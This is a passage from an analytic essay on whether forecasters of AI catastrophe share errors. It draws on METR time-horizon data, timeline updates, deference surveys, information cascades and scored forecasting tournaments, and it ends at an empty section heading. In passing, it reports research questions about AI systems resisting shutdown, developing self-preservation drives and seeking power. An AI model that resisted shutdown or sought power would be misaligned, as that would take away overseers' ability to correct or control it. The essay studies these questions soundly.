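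To show how weakly the data constrained forecasts, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points, given a plausible reason to ignore some of them. One curve reached superhuman coding within about a year, METR's own steady trend reached it between 2031 and 2035, and another levelled off before reaching it. titotal endorsed none of the six, but noted that most assumed that current trends would continue, that superhuman coding was possible in the near future and that METR's time horizons were a reasonable measure of progress. Although the dates differed widely, a flaw in that measure would therefore have affected most of the curves.

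The scenario's authors replied that they liked this part of the critique. Correcting the errors that titotal and another critic found, along with some smaller changes, moved one author's median date under the task-length method from August 2027 to November 2029. But the authors defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They also argued that people have to act on some guess about when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

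Both sides of this dispute used the same METR series. The AI Futures Project has since tried to rely on it less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that the task-length method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. They added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Their forecasts became only slightly earlier, which is mild evidence that relying on the METR series had not badly skewed them.

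### The forecasters who all moved together

Three months later, another METR study changed their forecasts substantially. METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 at less than 4 percent, even with its most aggressive forecaster's settings.

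All the authors then moved their forecasts in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This is an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors name the METR report as the biggest reason for the change.

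They also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate, and another used people's own reports of how much AI helps them work. The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it would normally be, because part of the evidence came from inside the same company. The forecasters also work together, so some may have persuaded others.

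People outside METR can't fully check its estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated acceleration varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the test results. It falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other companies.

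In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people revising their expectations because of the same report, though many others remained sceptical. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks that some forecasters are overreacting and that others should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what AI companies were already saying.

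If METR is right, everyone who read the report should expect advanced AI sooner, so it isn't necessarily a mistake for their forecasts to shift together. But ten people who change their forecasts because of one report don't provide ten confirmations of it. If METR's estimate is too high, it will have shifted all ten forecasts in the same direction.

### From arrival dates to catastrophe estimates

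A catastrophe estimate with a deadline depends on the chance that dangerous AI exists by then. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent once such AI exists, and the chance that it arrives in time rises from 10 to 60 percent, the total risk rises from 1 to 6 percent. The effect is smaller for distant deadlines, because many forecasters expect advanced AI well before then. For example, raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65 to 95 percent increases his total only from 5 to about 7.5 percent.

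An early date can also make the AI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals the companies intend. The expert panel's median probabilities of mass death by 2100 are 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Someone who accepts those medians would double their overall estimate from 4 to 8 percent by raising the chance of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent.

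A shared mistake about dates could therefore double many long-range estimates, or multiply short-range ones several times. It couldn't explain the 25-fold gap between Carlsmith's product and the superforecasters', because the superforecasters thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive by 2070 than he did.

### What keeps the two camps apart?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed about the risk from AI. It published the results in 2024. Eleven participants were concerned about AI, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

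The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics disagree only because they don't know the concerned group's arguments, at least for people who put in this much work.

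Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much either. One of the best short-term questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find AI systems capable of surviving on their own, for instance by resisting attempts to shut them down. Learning the answer would have narrowed a gap of about 23 percentage points by only about one point on average.

The researchers traced the disagreement to four expectations about the longer term:

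- how soon AI will far surpass people in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. Its members were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

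The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave this a 30 percent chance and the median concerned participant 40 percent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when disaster might come and how complete it would be.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in related circles recommended the concerned participants. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much forecasters in general disagree. But the study shows that people can know the same arguments and still rely on different premises.

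### Premises that both camps share

A mistaken premise held by only one camp can move that camp's estimates closer to the other's or further away. It can bias the whole range only if both camps hold it and it shifts both sets of estimates in the same direction. If Carlsmith and the superforecasters are both twice as confident as they should be about one step, his 5 percent should be 2.5 percent and their 0.2 percent should be 0.1 percent. Both estimates would be too high, but the ratio between them would still be 25 to 1. As with the climate models, the shared premise also has to be one that the evidence does not settle.

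The assumption that there will be strong incentives to build advanced AI meets part of this test. Carlsmith put the probability at 80 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 90 percent. If companies or governments turned out to have good reason to hold back, both estimates would be too high. But companies are spending large sums on AI, which suggests that the two camps agree because the evidence is good.

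Forecasters may also share the assumption that catastrophe would come as a single decisive event. Bates's model follows one AI through one series of hurdles, and the 22 participants argued about whether an AI could kill everyone. Carlsmith's chain is broader because it includes the combined effects of many systems' actions, though it still requires those systems to seek power. The two camps seem to have pictured similar events, but perhaps only because of how the questions were worded. When the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years, the sceptics raised their median from 0.12 to 30 percent. They evidently had other disasters in mind that the narrower question excluded. Such narrow questions would make the published numbers a poor guide to everything that could go wrong, even if the forecasters themselves had considered the wider range of harms.

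The assumption that current methods will lead to human-level AI or beyond is less widely shared. It underlies most of titotal's curves, but only 27 percent of the experts in Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning approaches could produce an AI better at science than the best human scientists. The average rating was 3.6 among safety researchers, 2.4 among academics and 2.3 among people in industry. Rapid progress since the survey may have changed some minds, but at the time this premise helped to divide the camps, so it couldn't have biased all of them in the same way.

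The three professions gave similar average ratings on whether AI will develop self-preservation drives (3.7, 3.4 and 3.4). Across the whole sample, however, belief in these drives was one of the things that separated people who saw AI as an agent from those who saw it as a tool. A survey that compared only the professions would have missed this division, because similar averages can hide disagreement within each group.

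METR's measurements are a better candidate for shared evidence, because people on both sides use them. titotal based a critique on the same series that the AI Futures Project used for its forecasts, and the 22 participants saw METR's future findings as one of the best short-term tests of their disagreement. If METR's tasks overstate or understate what AI can do in real workplaces, worried and sceptical forecasters could misjudge the pace of progress in the same direction. That error would affect their catastrophe estimates unequally. A superforecaster who gives a 5 percent chance that AI's power-seeking would end in a permanent loss of human control has little reason to change that figure just because a new model can complete longer programming tasks.

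## Do forecasters take their views from the same people?

Two forecasters can share an error without using the same argument or data if one has adopted the other's conclusion. Deference means adopting another person's view, or moving towards it, because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. It is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything. But it hides how much forecasters depend on each other, because a copied estimate looks the same as one that somebody worked out.

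In the comments under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a reader recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader asked a couple of those trusted people and traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who had treated the dozen opinions as independent evidence would have been far too sure of the prediction.

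### Ten opinions from one analyst

People who copy an analyst's number also copy the analyst's error, so they all share it. Suppose ten people start with equally large, unrelated errors, and nine of them move halfway towards the tenth, a respected analyst. Each of the nine becomes more accurate, with a typical error about 30 percent smaller, because their own error and the analyst's partly cancel. But the typical error of the group's average grows by about 80 percent, which makes that average only as accurate as the average of three people with unrelated errors. If the nine copy the analyst's number outright, the group's average is no more accurate than the analyst alone.

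Deferring can therefore be a good choice for each person and still mislead anyone who counts opinions.

### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because what others have said outweighs it. Suppose ten forecasters start out thinking advanced AI is equally likely to arrive "soon" or "late". Each studies the question privately and finds evidence that has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. They then announce their conclusions one at a time.

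The first forecaster's evidence points to "soon", which makes the odds 2 to 1, so she says "soon". The second's evidence also points to "soon", which raises the odds to 4 to 1. The third's evidence points to "late", which halves the odds to 2 to 1, but "soon" is still more likely, so he says "soon" too. The fourth learns nothing from his answer, because he would have said "soon" whatever his evidence showed. She and everyone after her therefore start from the same 4 to 1 odds as he did, and they also say "soon" whatever their own evidence shows.

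| Forecaster | Own evidence | Probability of "soon", given own evidence and earlier answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | soon | 67% | soon |
| 2nd | soon | 80% | soon |
| 3rd | late | 67% | soon |
| 4th to 10th | late | 67% | soon |

All ten say "soon", although eight of them have evidence for "late". Someone who saw all the evidence would put the probability of "soon" below 2 percent, but a listener who mistook the ten answers for independent judgements would put it at 99.9 percent.

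If forecasters follow their own evidence whenever the odds are even, a long line of them will settle on the wrong answer one time in five. A majority vote among 100 people who hadn't heard one another's answers would be wrong less than one time in 1,000.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe usually give percentages, which makes a cascade less likely. If the third forecaster had said "67 percent" after the second said "80 percent", everyone could have worked out that his evidence pointed the other way, but only if they knew he had heard the first two. A listener who took 67, 80 and 67 percent as separate judgements would multiply the odds, 2 × 4 × 2, and get 16 to 1, or 94 percent, when the three pieces of evidence together support only 67 percent.

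### Whom did forum users follow?

Sam Clarke (2022), whose post prompted the story about Hassabis, suspected that something like this was happening with "timelines", forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Clarke thought that only a small fraction of the people who quoted a date had worked it out for themselves. People might be treating each other's views as independent when all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that they would think the question was largely settled because they kept hearing the same answers. Ten was a guess, and the post invited readers to take a survey about whom they deferred to.

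In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, took the survey. They ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents' own judgement, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need by comparing it with the human brain.

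The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo (later an author of *AI 2027*), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each came up about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

The organisers also grouped sources whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano formed one cluster, Yudkowsky and his institute formed another, and Kokotajlo formed a third, so the five most popular people fell into three clusters. The clusters disagreed with one another. One respondent remembered Cotra's dates as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five or seven years away. People who follow different leaders can form camps, which widen the range of estimates.

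The popularity of "my own judgement" is evidence against Clarke's suspicion, but it is hard to know how strong that evidence is. One reader of the results thought some people might claim an independent view because it sounds good, even in an anonymous survey. The respondent who remembered the dates admitted they might have done this, even though their view came largely from spending time with people who held it. The survey also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each source, so someone who put their own judgement first and Cotra second might have relied on her a little or a great deal.

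Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents may not have been typical even of the two forums' users. The results are also four years old, from just before the release of ChatGPT, and they concern one community's estimates of arrival dates. Clarke suspected that people were similarly unclear about where their catastrophe estimates came from, but the survey had no question about this.

Some of the same people still serve as reference points. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that it would be reasonable for readers to combine the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and a third researcher, Ege Erdil. Their median dates differ widely, but all three spread their probability over many years, and Ord advises readers to do the same. Readers who follow this advice are still deferring, but to a range of views. To avoid adding to cascades of deference, one commenter on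 the essay states probabilities close to what they would be without deference, but finds it hard to separate independent views from deference after talking to so many people.

### Persuasion is different from copying

Clarke pointed out in the comments that accepting an argument you find convincing doesn't count as deference. If ten people accept the same argument, their views are still dependent, since they will all be wrong if it is. But if they checked the argument first, their agreement is some evidence for it. Suppose the argument has a flaw that each careful reader independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing. The chance that all ten miss it is less than 3 percent, whereas ten people who only copied the conclusion would have no chance of noticing it.

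The real chance of a missed flaw is probably higher, because readers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Readers who do find a flaw may also lose interest in the subject, which would leave a community of people the argument convinced.

People may not know whether they were persuaded or deferred. Another commenter on Clarke's post observed that someone who hears a date with technical reasons attached may think the reasons convinced them when they were actually deferring to the speaker. A speaker who believes in a date may also leave out the best arguments against it.

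A third commenter described "anti-deference", or rejecting a claim because of who makes it. The commenter's examples of people whose claims are rejected this way were the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, both sceptical of AI risk. If a whole community dismisses Marcus without checking his arguments, and he is right about something, its members will share an error even though none of them copied anyone.

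### Money, jobs and friendships

More recent evidence concerns people's ties to each other rather than whom they defer to. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping groups that have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its main activities, including AI forecasting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes from their work a warning about "epistemic monoculture", in which a close-knit group relies heavily on trust and reputation.

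Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes close ties among people who work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR, whose measurements many forecasters use, began as a project of Christiano's research centre and has hired people from Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the San Francisco area also have friends and partners at other safety groups or at the AI companies. According to the article, such closeness can lead people to mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

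Several of the best-known catastrophe estimates also have links to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith worked there, and it paid for both the superforecasters who assessed his premises and the study that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. But the superforecasters gave much lower estimates than Carlsmith, and the sceptics much lower ones than the concerned group, so shared funding didn't produce agreement in these cases. It may have had more effect on which questions people answered, since both projects covered outcomes that Open Philanthropy cared about.

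AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with people in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. Safety papers covered subjects such as deceptive AI and loss of control, while ethics papers covered present harms such as bias. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. People who study catastrophe therefore seldom write with the researchers most likely to consider it a distraction from present harms.

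The division is less sharp than that figure suggests, because 51 percent of these authors had used keywords from both fields. The analysis also left out forums, where much discussion of catastrophe takes place, and preprints that never reached a conference. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Transformer tested whether people with closer ties give more similar estimates of catastrophe.

### What happens when people see one another's answers?

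Experiments can measure social influence directly because the researchers know the right answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student worked alone, answered every question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, students saw their group's average answer, everyone's answers or nothing.

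Students who saw other people's answers moved much closer together, although nobody had tried to persuade them. The group's combined estimate hardly improved, and the students became more confident even though their range of answers was now a worse guide to the truth. The correct answer tended to lie nearer the edge of that range. Working outwards from the middle, the researchers typically had to include one more answer at each end to capture the truth than they did without social influence.

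Individual students still benefited. Their average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the answers. If the variance falls and the group's error barely changes, the typical student must be closer to the truth. As with the nine people who followed an analyst, seeing other answers helped the students but made their agreement less informative to an observer.

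Later research found that social influence can make groups more accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich results with a mathematical model and concluded that the effect depends on how accurate and diverse the group is at the start. Becker, Brackbill and colleagues (2017) had people estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, exchanging estimates made groups more accurate when influence was spread evenly and less accurate when it was concentrated. Influence can help if people with accurate estimates revise them less than people with inaccurate ones, because the group then moves towards the accurate estimates.

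In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that even concentrated influence tended to help when a few first answers were far too high. Those answers raise a simple average, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have given one of them. AI researchers' catastrophe estimates have a similar high tail, but a median already limits the effect of extreme answers, so a group that reports its median has less to gain from following a leader.

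The forum users in the 2022 survey drew on a few influential sources, much as in the concentrated arrangement. They probably didn't pick those sources at random, though the survey didn't cover their reasons. If they chose people who had studied the question closely, deferring to them could have produced more accurate dates than guessing on their own.

It also matters whether people form their own view before seeing other people's. According to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, seeing other people's votes can improve a group's decision if everyone votes independently first, but harms it if they don't. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts before participants worked in teams, whereas a newcomer to a forum will often see several famous people's estimates before forming their own. Some interviewers try to correct for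 this, such as the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), who asked experts to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others.

### Is the field too uniform?

Forecasters can also think alike because their field attracts or rewards a particular outlook. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the methods used to study existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. This approach draws on utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much total well-being they produce; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and transhumanism, the hope that technology will greatly improve human beings. They object that it defines existential risk as the loss of a vast amount of future value, and that most people don't share the values behind this definition.

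Beard and colleagues (2020) reviewed how researchers put numbers on existential risk. They found that people in the field still frequently cite figures from poorly applied methods, although better ones exist.

Values can affect an estimate, and may have done so when Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. But the criticism applies less to the tournament, because it asked about extinction or something close to it, which people can forecast without agreeing on how valuable the future is.

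People who take the distant future seriously also disagree about the probability of disaster. Christiano's estimates are far below Yudkowsky's. The field has also published some of its critics. *An Anthology of Global Risk* reprinted Cremer and Kemp's paper in 2024. A shared outlook could still influence which dangers people study. Researchers who expect technology to bring either paradise or extinction might spend little time on a slow decline.

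### People outside the network

Many of the people who have estimated the risk don't belong to this community. AI Impacts found its researchers through leading AI venues, not the forums, and they disagreed a lot about when AI would match human performance. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey didn't know what instrumental convergence meant. It is a basic term in AI safety, so they probably hadn't followed safety researchers closely. But AI researchers could be deferring to famous scientists in their own field, and neither survey covered this.

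Most superforecasters built their reputations on subjects other than AI. Four months of discussion during the tournament barely moved the median of either the superforecasters or the AI experts, which is good evidence that neither group deferred to the other. It is much weaker evidence against deference within a group, because a superforecaster who ignored the AI experts might still have trusted other superforecasters. Participants also had a reason to study each other's views, because the scoring rewarded correct guesses about other people's forecasts. If superforecasters did move towards one another, their median would reflect fewer than 88 independent judgements, even though the gap between the groups stayed the same.

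## Have forecasters who disagree been wrong in the same direction?

People who use the same data and trust the same experts may still be right. Their catastrophe estimates can't be checked against outcomes, but many of these people have also forecast how fast AI will improve, and some of those forecasts can now be scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI questions that will be answered within a couple of years.

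### Thirty-eight tournament questions

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
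| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give an event a 10 percent chance and see it happen, so one such result is weak evidence of poor forecasting. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'. But all four came from improvements in large language models. Forecasters who didn't foresee those improvements would have been wrong on all four questions, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four.

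Both groups also overestimated progress on some questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In all six cases, the experts and the superforecasters missed in the same direction. AI progressed faster than either group expected, and climate technology progressed more slowly. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Someone who knew only how far apart the two groups were could not have predicted these errors. But these cases were among the tournament's biggest surprises, so they don't show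 how often two groups miss in the same direction.

Results for the full set of 38 questions are more reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84 percent of the others. If everyone had made the same errors, the median would have been no more accurate than any individual forecast, so the errors must have been partly independent.

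It is harder to say how independent the participants' errors were, because the improvement is measured in units of how much their accuracy scores varied, which can't be converted directly into r, the correlation between their errors. Many of the 38 questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Some of the improvement may have come from these questions, where taking the median removes the influence of a few people who gave very high probabilities. The median forecasts were also no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Pooling seems to have removed a lot of the error that participants did not share, without helping the group foresee much beyond what the trend would predict.

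### An earlier contest

The tournament's participants had some warning that AI might surprise them. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the best score was about 68 percent. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

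The 50.3 percent result on MATH came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7 percent, so the same forecast would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier. A single outcome can therefore be a poor guide even to the direction of an error. The MMLU result and later MATH scores make the evidence of an underestimate convincing.

Forecasters outside the main contest also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one AI actually reached by 2022. Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50 percent by 2025, and he suspects that a typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted a lower score than he did.

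Some of the shared error on Hypermind came from its software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he did not think it would have covered the MATH result. Comparing the participants' reasons would not have revealed this source of shared error, because it was unrelated to their beliefs.

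The forecasters were too low on some measures and too high on at least one. AI became better at recognising images altered to fool it, but somewhat more slowly than they had predicted.

A year later, the forecasters' errors no longer all had the same sign, because people who had seen the same surprise drew different lessons from it. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared several forecasts made in the summer of 2022, after the surprise, with the scores in June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, slightly below his own median forecast, while the MMLU score was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

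The 50.3 percent result also surprised the tournament's superforecasters, who had first given only a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. They then raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. A shared source made the forecasters more accurate in this case, but the superforecasters still gave only a 9.3 percent chance to the score that AI eventually reached.

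### When forecasters expected too much

More recent errors are less one-sided. Around the end of 2024, a group of 421 people predicted how far AI would progress in a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly early in their careers and mostly worried about AI. Half expected AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

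| Measure for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
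| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The participants were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. A new OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was open, which made that benchmark easier to forecast for participants who joined late.

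The explanations that a few dozen people gave for their answers show how a shared argument can mislead. Many respondents thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. They lowered their forecasts accordingly, and the score was 20 points above the median forecast. On revenue, everyone started from an already outdated figure that the organisers had supplied. Epoch AI estimates that a correct starting figure and growth at the top of the range that respondents assumed would have given about $19 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for at most $3 billion of a $14 billion underestimate. Most of the error came from expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold.

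*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026 with partly different measures and estimated the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

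A scenario is not the same as a forecast, and Lifland's own median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the scenario's. Still, the scenario's writers and the survey's participants both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and expected the public to worry about AI more than it did. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest predictive error was about public attention, though they think the poll they chose may be a poor measure of it. Both groups take AI risk seriously, while the 2022 superforecasters mostly did not. Forecasters within each camp have shared errors, but the two camps have not always erred in the same direction.

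### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In 2022, forum users deferred to Ajeya Cotra's views on timelines more than to anyone else's. She came third among the 421 participants, which is some evidence that the forum users had chosen well. In January 2026 she published new predictions, and she soon thought some of them were too low.

One forecast concerned METR's time horizon for software, the length of task that AI completes half the time. In January, Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 60 percent chance to the range from 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already manage tasks of about 12 hours, compared with five for the leading model a month earlier. Cotra then raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But METR had few tasks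 that long, and its 95 percent range for the new model, 5.3 to 66 hours, contained all of her original range. The measurement was therefore weak evidence that the January forecast was wrong, especially with ten months to go.

Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80 percent chance and the other five about 20 percent. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August. AI systems had finished two Pokémon games and earned full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably also produced a simple story-based video game, but none was close to organising a wedding. Cotra thought the prediction that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal had come true "in spirit", because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions. People doubted, however, that it could explain the results well enough.

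She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent sooner than she had expected. The count of completed tasks suggests a modest error. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, which at a steady pace means about three by mid-August. It had completed about four. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her that her predictions were probably too bullish. If they had written down lower probabilities, they would have erred in the same direction as she did, and by more.

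Another forecaster reports a similar error in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results are easy and cheap to check, but the figure now looks more like 20 times. Cotra had also noticed that AI was doing better on very precisely specified projects than METR's measurements suggested. Forecasters who relied on those measurements would all have underestimated AI's ability to do this kind of work.

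### How often do experts err together?

AI forecasts with known outcomes are too few and too closely related to give a good estimate of how much error forecasters share. Other fields have more data. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined every study in a database at Delft University of Technology. According to an earlier description of the database, cited in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), it contained 45 studies, in which experts on subjects such as nuclear power, banking, volcanoes and dams had given more than 7,000 probability distributions. Each study included test questions whose true answers the organisers could find.

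*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports that 93 percent of the studies Wilson tested had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. This need not mean that most of the experts were so closely correlated. Williams and colleagues asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers. The errors of one pair had a correlation of 0.68, which the paper calls typical given Wilson's finding. But the other two pairs had correlations of −0.63 and −0.02, so the average for the panel was close to zero.

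If a study needs only one closely matched pair to count, many studies will count by chance. On ten questions, two people whose errors are unrelated have nearly a 2 percent chance of a correlation above 0.67. A panel of ten experts contains 45 pairs, so about half of such panels would include at least one pair that correlated this closely by chance. The 93 percent figure is well above that, which suggests real dependence, but the average of 0.39 that Cooke found in 40 panels is a better guide to how strong the dependence is.

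On two of the ten questions, all three specialists' answers were too high, and so was the result of every method of combining them. No formula for averaging their separate answers could have corrected the error, but the specialists came closer to the truth when they met to discuss the questions, because they thought harder about the period the questions covered.

Wilson compared correlations in experts' errors and found that experts were more likely to miss together on the same question than to keep missing in the same direction across different questions. The tournament shows the same pattern, since the participants who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. Wilson also found that when experts' errors were correlated, statistical models made better forecasts if they accounted for the correlation.

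### From AI progress to catastrophe

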